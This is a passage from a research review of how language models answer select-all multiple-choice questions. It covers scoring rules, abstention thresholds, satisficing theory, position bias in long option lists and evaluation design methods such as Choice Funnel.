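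A test-taker who knows less can expect a lower F1, so the threshold for ticking an option falls too. Lipton and colleagues show that in the extreme case where every option seems equally likely to be correct, the best response is to tick everything, even if few options are correct. They consider this undesirable in practice. A system that labels biomedical articles, for example, could add rare subject headings to many articles because it can't tell where those headings belong.

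Ticking every option can also earn a high F1 when most options are correct. The traditional Chinese medicine questions described earlier have an average of 3.5 correct options out of five, so ticking all five would score about 0.8.

### What a guesser can expect

Five options can form 31 non-empty sets, so someone who picks one at random has a 1 in 31 chance (3.2%) of an exact match. If the guesser knows that at least two options are correct, 26 sets remain and the chance rises to 3.8%. If the guesser knows that exactly two are correct, only 10 sets remain and the chance is 10%.

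Partial credit can give a guesser much more than all-or-nothing scoring. Since 2025, Vietnam's national high school graduation exam has included questions with four statements that students mark true or false. Getting one, two, three or four right earns 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that someone who flips a coin for each statement gets full marks 1 time in 16 but averages 0.306 points. Guessing on an ordinary four-option question would average 0.25 of the available credit.

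Guessers can do better still if the answer key has a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found that marking the statements true, true, false, false on every question usually beat flipping a coin. This earned between 11% and 24% of the whole exam's marks, while coin-flipping would earn about 12%. A model could therefore gain marks by repeating a pattern learned from old answer keys, without understanding any of the questions.

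### Partial credit and penalties

Some scoring rules change the score without changing the best number of ticks. The Vietnamese scheme gives half marks for judging three of four statements correctly, but each additional correct judgment still raises the mark. So if the statements are independent, students should mark a statement true when its probability of being true is above 0.5, as they would if each statement earned equal credit.

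In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) applied 41 scoring methods to old exam answers from German dental students. On questions with five or six true/false statements, the average score was 0.86 with equal credit for each statement, 0.51 when only a perfect answer earned credit, and 0.02 with a penalty for imperfect answers. The exams' pass mark was 0.6, so the choice of rule could decide whether a typical answer met it. But the students had answered before the researchers applied the rules, so the results can't show how students would have responded to these rules.

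Some partial-credit rules discourage ticking. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) used one from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. A complete correct set earns 1 point and an incomplete one earns 0.25 for each correct option, but a single wrong option reduces the score to zero. Under this rule, the test-taker in the example should tick A and B, for an expected score of 0.42. If any wrong tick also lost half a point, the best response would be to tick A alone, which has a slightly higher expected score than ticking both (0.245 compared with 0.239), even though the test-taker expects two or three options to be correct.

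### Do people respond to the rule?

Elimination scoring asks people to mark the options they think are wrong. In one version, each wrong option they mark earns a point, but marking the correct one reduces the score to zero. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* points out that a guesser's expected score then depends on how many options they mark. With $n$ options, one of them correct, someone who marks $k$ at random can expect

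$$k \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

points. With five options, the best choice is to mark two or three, for an expected 1.2 points. A guesser who marks exactly two options every time may therefore be playing the rule well.

Evidence from students suggests that people respond to such scoring rules. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared elimination with negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for blanks. Students guessed less with elimination, but their average grade was no higher. The two formats differed in what students had to do as well as in how they earned points, so the scoring alone may not explain the reduction in guessing.

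*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* notes that when students have only partial knowledge, their choices depend on their personality as well as what they know. Penalties can therefore make a test partly measure willingness to take risks, a concern that *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* also raises. Two students with the same knowledge might tick different numbers of options because one is more cautious.

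### How a rule could reach a model

A scoring rule can affect a model's answers only if the model knows about the rule or anticipates it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), for example, tested products that look up documents before answering. A wrong answer lost 4 points and a right one earned 1, so answering raised the expected score only when confidence was above 0.8. But the products weren't told about the penalty. The scores therefore measure how well their usual behavior suited the rule, not how they would have behaved if they had known it.

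A scoring rule can influence a model most directly when the prompt states it. It can also influence the model through training, where developers may reward some answers more than others. A model could also learn habits from the exams in its training text, such as how many answers a select-all question usually has. Xu and colleagues suggest that single-answer questions cause under-selection, which can be read as an incentive explanation because selecting a second option never helps on such questions.

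Researchers can also build the rule into the scoring. Xu and colleagues set the small models' probability thresholds to maximize the Jaccard index. The models weren't given this measure, and it can't easily explain why they selected too few options. In the worked example, the best number of options to select is three under the Jaccard index and two under exact match.

### Telling models the rule

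*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) suggests using negative marking and elimination scoring to discourage models from guessing. Exams for people rarely use such rules, partly because they can make students anxious, which the researchers don't consider a problem for models. But the rules can change a model's choices only if the model can act on them.

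Arora and colleagues tested GPT-4 on an entrance exam in which 186 of the 515 problems allow several correct answers. Its score fell when they told it the marking scheme, including the penalties, and they concluded that prompting alone didn't enable it to judge the risk of a wrong answer. The result combines different kinds of questions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 selected more or fewer options. The model also dates from 2023.

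Applying a threshold outside the model worked better. Arora and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question several times, measured its confidence in each option by the share of answers that included it, and tuned the threshold on separate questions. With this method, GPT-4's score was in the top 10–20% of human scores on the 2023 exam.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied the effect of stated rules more closely, using 12 versions of small open models and short factual questions. The prompt gave a threshold $t$. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining $t$, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right was above $t$. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9, which is equivalent to raising the penalty $c$ from 1 to 9, should make models abstain more, but they abstained 5.5 percentage points less.

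A change in wording had a much larger effect. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 still barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 points. Abstention already had little room to rise, but it hadn't risen without the line either. Someone who compared only the prompts with and without the line might have thought the models were responding to the risk of being wrong.

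The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their chances of being right. To check this, Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Being unable to estimate their chances therefore can't be the whole explanation, although some of the models also relied on their own assessment of the answer.

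More capable models may do better. Moon cites an earlier study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) told 31 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about several scoring rules. Under its version of negative marking, a wrong answer to a question with $n$ options lost $1/(n-1)$ points, so answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above $1/n$. The most likely option always has at least that chance, so abstaining can never raise the expected score.

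Command-R+ nevertheless abstained more than any other model on all three tests. On MMLU's four-option questions, it got 75.1% right under ordinary scoring. Those answers would have scored 0.668 under negative marking, but it actually scored 0.618. The prompt told models to abstain "if you are not confident", and Command-R+ may have followed that instruction instead of working out whether abstaining would improve its score. GPT-5 rarely abstained, which is consistent with the scoring rule, but a model that ignored the rule would do the same.

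The study's two elimination rules are closer to a select-all item, because they let models mark any number of options. Under the first rule, marking the correct option reduced the score to zero, so someone who has no idea which of five options is correct should mark two or three. The prompt for the second rule described a 5-point penalty for marking the correct option, so the same person should mark none. A model that responds to incentives should mark fewer options under the second rule when unsure. The scores alone can't show whether models did this, because the two rules can give different scores for the same selections.

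### Training models on a rule

A training reward could create a threshold that a model later applies without being told. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above $\tau$. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common reward for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions implicitly sets this threshold at 0.5, however hard the questions are.

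The same reasoning applies to select-all questions. A reward for exact matches would favor the set most likely to be completely right, while a reward for correct selections with no penalty for wrong ones would favor selecting everything. A model trained on the second reward could over-select on every test, including those that penalize over-selecting. These are predictions, because both papers concern single answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also notes that an incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its true chance of being right.

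Moon tried to train a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow stated thresholds by giving it examples of when to answer and when to abstain. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained with four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. However, this version answered 93% of questions at 0.75 when the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words", an instruction unrelated to the scoring rule.

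## Whether satisficing explains what models do

Satisficing explains a person's missing ticks by assuming that answering takes effort and that the person can save some of it. It also assumes that how much they save depends on the difficulty of the task and on their ability and motivation, and that saving effort produces recognizable patterns in the answers, such as a preference for the top of a list. A language model could leave out correct options for the same reason, but only if these assumptions also hold for the model. Researchers have tested most of them, though rarely on select-all items.

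### How well the theory holds for people

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015. Of the articles that examined task difficulty, 74.4% found that it significantly affected answer quality. The figures were 68.4% for motivation and 60.9% for ability. These figures seem to include effects opposite to those the theory predicts, so the counts for each indicator of satisficing are more informative.

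| Sign of satisficing | Articles examining it | Effect as predicted | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Leaving questions unanswered | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| Giving many items the same rating | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |

Satisficing theory predicts order effects and "don't know" answers fairly well, but results on acquiescence and repeated ratings contradicted it almost as often as they supported it. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people also agree with statements for reasons other than satisficing, including culture. Their review has no separate category for the number of options people tick, so it offers only indirect evidence about select-all items.

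The evidence is weaker for Krosnick's idea that the three causes multiply each other's effects. Sixty-four articles examined more than one cause, and half of them reported a significant interaction. The true share could be lower, because journals tend to publish positive results.

Roberts and colleagues also noticed that researchers with negative results usually concluded that their respondents hadn't satisficed, not that the theory was wrong. With models, this habit would make the theory impossible to refute, because a model that favored early options would count as satisficing and one that didn't would count as optimizing.

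### What effort a model could save

Under first-token scoring, a model has no obvious way to save effort, because processing the whole prompt and producing probabilities for the next token takes about the same computation whichever letter gets the highest probability. Yet six of the seven small models that Xu and colleagues scored this way had larger shortfalls than any of the larger models in their study. Those small models can't have left options out to save work on the question. They may have learned crude rules during training, but that would limit their ability rather than show that they chose to do less.

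A model that writes out its reasoning has more room to save computation than one that answers immediately, because every token uses computation and the model can write 200 tokens or 20,000 before it answers. Reasoning length is therefore the closest counterpart to the time a person spends on a question. It also has an advantage over answering time, because researchers can limit it directly instead of only measuring it.

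Training could also push models to reason less, since developers can reward short reasoning. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with a version built to reason more briefly. On a set of hard problems, the two were about equally accurate when each could use up to 32,000 tokens, but the original did better when there was no limit. Trading some accuracy on hard problems for shorter reasoning is the nearest thing in a model to what Simon meant by satisficing.

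### Does longer reasoning bring more complete answers?

Students who spent longer on a check-all list marked more options, although ticking the extra boxes also took time. If models leave options out because they reason too little, more reasoning should help them find the missing ones.

The evidence from select-all questions is thin. In Xu and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 did little better with its thinking mode on than off. Of the 20 larger models, the five trained to reason at length fell 0.25 options short on average, and the other 15 fell 0.50 short. But those 15 include several weaker models, and Xu and colleagues asked all 20 to reason step by step. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at great length, fell more than 0.50 options short.

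Turning a thinking mode on or off is also a poor way to vary effort, because it can change more than the length of the reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words like "some" and "or", deals with this by capping the number of thinking tokens while keeping the model and prompt template the same. No published experiment seems to have done this with select-all items.

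Research on other kinds of questions suggests that more reasoning alone may not be enough for models to answer well. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between courses of action at decision points in long tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 0.2 points lower than at the lowest, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 2.2 points higher. Both models already reasoned longest on the hardest questions, so they weren't reducing their effort there. The likely problem was that the evidence needed to choose well appeared only later in the task.

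Longer reasoning isn't always more careful either. *Concise-9B* also looks at 387 pairs of attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same problem, one right and one wrong. The shorter attempt was right in 60% of them. A model may write more because it is stuck, just as a slow survey respondent may be confused rather than careful. Raising the limit on reasoning length did improve accuracy, apparently because it let long attempts finish.

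Researchers also need to check how much reasoning the model actually did. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, and its accuracy on school math problems hardly changed. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) got more accurate answers from other uses of computation, such as taking a model's most common answer over several attempts, than from allowing more thinking.

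More reasoning could make a list longer without making it better. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after a little reasoning. With more reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. On a select-all item, a model could similarly reason its way to wrong options. An increase in the number of options selected would therefore support the effort explanation only if recall rose without a similar fall in precision.

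### Very long lists

Satisficing should increase with the length of the list, because longer lists should be harder. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 99 correct ones. They placed each of 30 incorrect sentences in 1,000 random lists at each list length. The last column shows how far the share of answers in the first ten positions exceeded the share of correct answers there.

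| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Excess in first ten positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 2.5 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1.5 points |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 52.6 points |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31.2 points |

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested models with up to 640 options, again with one correct answer per question. On medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 got 98.5% right with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Three smaller open models got between 0% and 9% right with 640. The researchers also had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, reason step by step or critique their first choice. These methods sometimes raised accuracy, but it still fell as the list grew.

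The fall alone doesn't show that the models became careless. Suppose each wrong option has the same small, independent chance $q$ of looking better than the right one. A model that considered every option equally carefully would then choose correctly from $N$ options with probability

$$(1-q)^{N-1}$$

GPT-5.4's accuracy with five options implies that $q$ is about 0.4%. The formula then predicts 55% accuracy with 160 options and 9% with 640, and GPT-5.4 did much better than that. The assumption of equal chances is unrealistic, since some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more tempting. But the formula shows that accuracy can fall steeply as options are added, even if a model remains just as careful.

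A better test is whether a model judges the same options less accurately in a longer list. Lin and colleagues split lists of 160 options into small groups, had Llama-3.1-8B pick a winner from each, and repeated this with the winners until one was left. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages. If the model's judgment of each option were fixed, splitting the list would not change the result, because the option that won the full list would also win its group and every later round.

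The model's result resembles Thomas and Klein's finding that people marked fewer of the same five products when the list also included others. It is good evidence that long lists make this model's judgments worse, although splitting the list also gave the model more computation.

Prompt length probably isn't the main reason. Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, which changed accuracy by at most 8.5 points. This test doesn't fully rule out length, since a prompt with 160 diagnoses has about 18,600 tokens. But accuracy also fell when models classified scientific papers, where a prompt with 160 options had only about 1,400 tokens. Lee and Son reached a similar conclusion by adding irrelevant text to shorter lists, except that HyperCLOVAX-Think was very sensitive to the content of the added text.

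### Favoring the top of a long list

When Lin and colleagues had models choose from a list of 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B picked one from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. The preference remained when the options were numbered in reverse, so the models weren't just favoring low numbers. Rupprecht and colleagues found that models favored the end of short rating scales, but their study did not include this control.

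Satisficing predicts primacy in a long written list, but these models processed every option. When Lin and colleagues moved the correct answer further down, Llama was more likely to keep the wrong option it had favored among the earlier ones. This is closer to Couper and colleagues' suggestion about people, that later options have to beat an early favorite, than to a reader giving up halfway.

Lee and Son also tested the same 30 errors among easier correct sentences, which provides a further check on difficulty. A model that gets nearly everything right has little chance to show a preference for early positions, so the fair comparison uses only wrong answers. Among EXAONE's wrong answers to 100-option questions, the excess in the first ten positions was about 7 points with the easier sentences and 36 with the full range. For HyperCLOVAX-Think, it rose from 45 to 67 points. Harder options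 therefore made both models rely more on position, even after allowing for their extra errors.

This is the best evidence that difficulty affects models as the theory predicts, but the pattern doesn't hold for all of them. The two Gemini models showed almost no preference for early options when they were unsure. A.X-4.0 favored later options, giving 8% of its answers to the first 20 options and 23% to the last 20. All of these questions had a single correct answer. On a select-all item, a preference for early options would change which options a model chose, but not necessarily how many.

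### Small and large models

Krosnick's formula implies that difficulty should matter most when ability is low. Lin and colleagues' results on 1,000 passage-finding questions fit this. When the number of options rose from five to 160, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, the largest of the three. However, the careful but fallible model described above would show the same pattern. If a weaker model is more likely to prefer each wrong option, it falls further behind as options are added.

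The number of options models choose on select-all questions is a more direct test of satisficing. If less able models save more effort, they should leave out more options. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same developers in Xu and colleagues' study.

| Smaller model | Count difference | Larger model | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.12 | Llama 3.1 405B | −0.39 |
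| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.39 | GPT-4.1 | −0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.22 | Claude 3 Opus | −0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.18 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.46 |

The Llama and GPT models follow the prediction that more capable models select more options, while the Claude models do the opposite. The larger Claude models also had higher precision, so they may have applied a stricter standard to each option. A theory based on saving effort doesn't lead us to expect this pattern.

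*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) explicitly applies satisficing to models. Li had three Llama 3.1 models label the main contribution of 816 biomedical papers, then changed the order of the options or asked which contributions were not the main one. The smallest model changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of its labels, depending on the revision to the question. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, changed just over 5% on average. Labels changed most often for the rarest kind of paper.

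Li compares the changes in the models' answers to the behavior of survey respondents who guess from the order of the questions. But each model's answer was a single token, so the models couldn't have saved effort by thinking less. The changes are better evidence of weak preferences, which a small influence can reverse, than of satisficing.

### Does anything correspond to motivation?

Motivation is the hardest premise of satisficing theory to apply to models. People tire during a questionnaire, but a model that gets each question in a separate prompt starts afresh every time. People may also care about the topic or want to help the researcher, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a model.

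*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) looked for behavior that resembles motivation. The researchers gave five models about 1,300 short tasks and asked them to rate their motivation for each. The ratings were consistent when the researchers asked twice. They correlated with the quality of the answers, as judged by a language model (0.33), and more weakly with their length (0.18). But the tasks with low ratings included counting from one to a billion, which no model would do well. Some tasks may get both low ratings and poor answers because they are impossible.

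A stronger test kept the task the same and added a sentence before it. When the sentence described the task as futile or meaningless, the models wrote shorter answers, which the judge rated lower for effort and quality. Sentences meant to motivate had mixed effects, although the threat of losing money consistently made answers longer.

This looks like the human pattern, but the sentence about futility included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions might treat as a request for a quick answer. A useful control would be to ask for a short answer without mentioning motivation. If quality fell just as much, motivation would not be needed to explain the drop.

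Nahum and colleagues suggest that models may learn patterns of motivation from text about people, but they make no claim about the models' inner states. One of their results fits this suggestion well. People expected a human, but not a language model, to be motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, yet the models reported high motivation.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models put more effort into questions worth more points. They gave seven reasoning models math exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a points value for each question and one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. A model trying to maximize its score should use more tokens on high-value questions that it can solve. The table shows how closely the number of tokens used on a question followed its position, difficulty and points, where 0 means no relationship.

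| Questions in exam | Position | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models reasoned less about later questions, largely regardless of how many points they were worth. In the 20-question exams, the five open models gave no reasoning for 51% of the questions on average. A model that works through the questions in order without tracking its token limit will run out of tokens before the end, which is a simpler explanation than the kind of fatigue that survey respondents feel near the end of a questionnaire.

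Telling the open models to plan raised the share of questions they seriously attempted in these exams from 40% to 54%, but they still didn't favor the valuable ones. Perhaps they can't control their reasoning well enough to respond to the stakes, since Qwen3-8B couldn't keep to a requested length even on single questions. Whatever the reason, these results don't support the idea that models work harder when an answer matters more. The evidence that people do this is also weak, because those who presumably cared more about a topic didn't reliably give better answers.

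### A shared mechanism, imitation or coincidence

There are three ways to explain why people and models both leave options out:

- Models save effort, as people do.
- Models imitate the answers of people who saved effort.
- Models do it for an unrelated reason that happens to give a similar result.

The effort explanation can apply only where a model can do less work. It therefore can't apply to the small models under first-token scoring, but it may apply to models that reason before answering. It predicts that the same model will select more of the correct options on the same select-all items when given more room to reason. It also predicts that a model will sometimes miss obviously correct options, especially near the end of a list, because it skips part of the list. A model that instead applies a strict standard should mostly leave out doubtful options.

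Models could plausibly imitate human survey respondents because they learn from text that people wrote. Braun started from this idea when testing whether models share people's tendency to agree, but in English the models answered yes less often than their neutral choices between the same answers would suggest. Other results also fit imitation poorly. Models favored the last option on short written scales, where people tend to favor the first. When Doudkin's models played survey respondents, most of them selected more options than real people did. Imitation may still explain how models write about motivation, but there is little evidence that it explains how many options they select.

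Models can also select too few options for reasons unrelated to satisficing, such as training on single-answer questions, stopping a list too early or applying a strict standard. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) tested models on facts about genes and found that precision was almost always higher than recall on questions with several correct answers. This result alone can't identify the cause, because a model that skipped options would produce the same pattern as one that considered every option and kept only those it was sure of.

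Three experiments could help separate the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | Models save effort | Models imitate people | Single-answer training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow one model more reasoning on the same items | More correct options, few extra wrong ones | Little change | Little change |
| Train copies on answers from careful or careless survey respondents | Little difference | The "careless" copy selects fewer | Little difference |
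| Train copies with more or fewer single-answer questions | Little difference | Little difference | More such questions lead to fewer selections |

A gain from more reasoning wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model could also use the extra reasoning to correct a habit learned from single-answer questions. Both explanations can also be true. Training might give a model a habit of stopping early, and a limit on its reasoning might make the habit worse.

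For now, the most likely explanation for the small models' large shortfalls is first-token scoring, which can keep the number of options they select low even without satisficing. Models that reason at length may sometimes reason too little about a long list, but no experiment has yet shown that this is why they leave options out.

### Using the theory without the psychology

Researchers can still use the survey theory to decide what to test, even if models don't satisfice. For example, Li used the labels from the Llama models to test whether papers that made a technical advance got fewer citations than papers that reported a new finding. They got significantly fewer according to the 70-billion-parameter model's original labels, but the difference was not significant with labels from the reversed question. A researcher who had asked the question in only one form would not have known that the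 conclusion depended on the form.

The reversed question was also harder, because it combined a negation with options such as "New finding or New theory", so the comparison can't show which labels were right. It does show that the citation result was fragile, regardless of why the model's answers changed.

The choice of remedy depends more on the cause. Lin and colleagues shuffled long lists and combined a model's answers across the orders, which raised accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. Shuffling can reduce an order effect whether it comes from saved effort, a habit from training or something else. Telling a model to examine each option helps only if the model had been neglecting some of them. That instruction didn't raise the count when Xu and colleagues tried it.

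## Designing multi-answer evaluations and comparing models with people

Researchers can reduce the effects of answer format and option order in several ways, but each has drawbacks, and some change what the test measures.

### Shuffling options and comparing formats

Shuffling the options is the remedy for order effects that takes the least computation, since one shuffle per question needs no extra runs of the model. A random order stops any one order from affecting every answer in the same way, though it doesn't remove order effects. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, discuss this for the order in which people label items, but it also applies to options. Asking each question in several orders multiplies the runs, but it also shows how much the answers depend on order. Options such as "None of the above" or "Both A and B" can't be moved freely.

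Xu and colleagues reshuffled the options in SATA-Bench once and retested some of the same models. Precision fell by about 35 points for Claude 3 Haiku and about 4 for Llama 3.1 405B. They conclude that models learn to rely on the fixed order of answers in their training data, but they had already shuffled the options when they made the questions. The old order was therefore as random as the new one, and the average score should hardly have changed. A 35-point fall looks more like an error, such as checking the new letters against the old answer key.

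Survey researchers compare formats by randomly assigning each person to one format, because someone who has just answered a list will remember it when answering the yes/no questions. A model that gets each prompt separately has no access to earlier prompts or answers, so researchers can give it every question in every format and compare the answers question by question. This takes more runs but makes the comparison more precise, because each format includes the same hard questions. If runs are expensive, randomly assigning each question to one format is still fair, but the result will be noisier.

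### "None of the above" and separate yes/no questions

A "None of the above" option lets respondents show that they considered the list and found nothing that applied. But people can also use it to finish quickly, and models tended to avoid it on single-answer questions even when it was correct.

Sometimes few people choose an answer option that would save them effort. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half of the people labeling texts could answer "don't know". Fewer than 3% did, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change.

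Asking a separate yes/no question about each option raised recall in most of the small models that Xu and colleagues tested, but it lowered precision and required more than nine times as many runs. It also meant that the model didn't see the other options when it answered. Researchers could avoid the extra runs and the missing context by asking for a yes or no on every option in a single prompt.

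### Reporting more than exact match

Precision, recall and count difference take almost no extra work to report, because researchers can calculate them from answers they already have. They can also show differences that exact match misses. In Xu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B and the non-experts had the same exact-match score, but a far larger share of the model's selections were correct. Publishing the options selected on each question would let other researchers apply a different scoring rule.

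Telling a model how many options are correct raised exact match more than any other prompt change Xu and colleagues tested, but it also changes the task. A model given the number only has to rank the options and take that many from the top, instead of deciding whether each one is good enough to select.

If the prompt states how many options are correct and the model selects that many, its count difference is zero, whatever it would have done without the hint. Precision and recall also become equal, because every wrong selection takes the place of a correct one. For example, a model that gets three of four correct options must also have selected one wrong option, so both measures are 3/4. A test that states the number therefore can't show whether a model tends to select too many or too few options. It also fits some real tasks poorly, since a moderator checking a post for several kinds of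 abuse doesn't know in advance how many there are.

### How Choice Funnel works

Xu and colleagues' Choice Funnel method selects one option at a time. In each round, it applies a PriDe-style correction and takes the most probable letter. It stops when the model chooses "None of the above" or as soon as it has added an option with a probability above 0.9.

Suppose a model must choose which of six topics fit a news item on a wheat tender, and the correct answers are wheat and grain. In the first round, the model gives wheat a probability of 0.60 and grain 0.30. Wheat ranks highest but is below the stopping threshold of 0.9, so the method selects wheat, removes it from the list, adds "None of the above", reletters the options and repeats the question. In the second round, grain gets 0.80, also below 0.9, so the method selects it and continues. In the third, "None of the above" gets the highest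 probability, and the method stops with both correct topics selected. If wheat had got 0.95 in the first round, the method would have stopped there and missed grain.

Xu and colleagues report that Choice Funnel improved exact match by 29.87% over separate yes/no questions. This figure is the average relative gain for five models, excluding the two reasoning models. The average score rose 4.6 percentage points, from 18.9% to 23.5%. Choice Funnel needed 64% fewer runs than the yes/no questions, but more than three times as many as reading the answer from one list.

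The letter correction accounts for part of the gain, adding 2.4 to 3.8 points to exact match in the three models that Xu and colleagues tested with and without it. Replacing "None of the above" with "I don't know" lowered exact match by 1 to 2 points and made the models select more options. Xu and colleagues suggest that models tend to give a wrong answer rather than say they don't know. A simpler explanation is that "None of the above" becomes true once the model has selected every correct option, while "I don't know" doesn't.

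The stopping rule strongly affects how many options a model selects. The table compares a rule that stops only at "None of the above" with one that also stops when an option's probability is above 0.9.

| Model | Stopping rule | Exact match | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | "None" only | 29.2% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 85.6% | 9,380 |
| Phi-3 7B | Both | 29.3% | 61.9% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 6,339 |
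| Llama 3 8B | "None" only | 19.5% | 60.1% | 69.2% | 85.8% | 10,212 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 19.9% | 50.4% | 78.7% | 56.2% | 4,975 |
| Bloomz 7B | "None" only | 12.2% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 89.6% | 13,758 |
| Bloomz 7B | Both | 20.2% | 46.2% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 5,440 |

Recall is higher than precision with the "None" rule alone and lower with both rules, which suggests all three models went from selecting too many options to selecting too few. Xu and colleagues conclude that using both rules works best. The combination did give the best exact-match results, although only Bloomz gained much, and it needs far fewer runs. But the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit, was higher for all three models with the "None" rule alone.

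Choice Funnel relies on first-token probabilities, so it doesn't work with many commercial models and doesn't suit models that reason before answering. Researchers could adapt it for these models by repeatedly asking for the best remaining choice until the model writes "None of the above". This version would lack the letter correction and the 0.9 rule, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

### What wrong answers reveal

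Exact match also ignores which wrong options a model chose. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these choices in a statistical model of how 189 language models answered 31,554 questions from 14 tests. Each question had one correct answer.

They started from the nominal response model, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972 for tests taken by people. It gives the probability that test-taker $j$ chooses option $k$ as

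$$P_{jk} = \frac{e^{a_k\theta_j + c_k}}{\sum_m e^{a_m\theta_j + c_m}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the test-taker's ability, $c_k$ is the option's basic appeal, and $a_k$ determines how that appeal changes with ability.

One of their examples is a question whose correct answer is "the Sun" and whose wrong options include "Saturn". Suppose the only other option is "the Moon", the basic appeals are all zero, and $a$ is 1 for the Sun, 0 for Saturn and −1 for the Moon. When test-takers answer wrongly, those with ability −1 choose Saturn 27% of the time and those with ability 1 choose it 73% of the time. Choosing Saturn is therefore a sign of higher ability than choosing the Moon, though both are wrong.

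Fei and colleagues added three features for language models:

$$P_{jk} \propto \exp\left[(1-G_j)\,s_j\,(a_k\theta_j + c_k + \delta_{jk}) + G_j\,\rho_{jk}\right]$$

The term $s_j$ describes how strongly a model concentrates its probability on a few options, and $\delta_{jk}$ is its preference for a position in the list. As a question becomes too hard for the model, $G_j$ rises towards 1 and gives more weight to $\rho_{jk}$, the model's usual pattern of guessing.

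The full model predicted the chosen option for 70.7% of answers it hadn't seen, compared with 64.3% for the best model based only on whether answers were right or wrong. Fei and colleagues calculate that knowing which wrong option a model chose roughly doubles the information a question gives about its ability.

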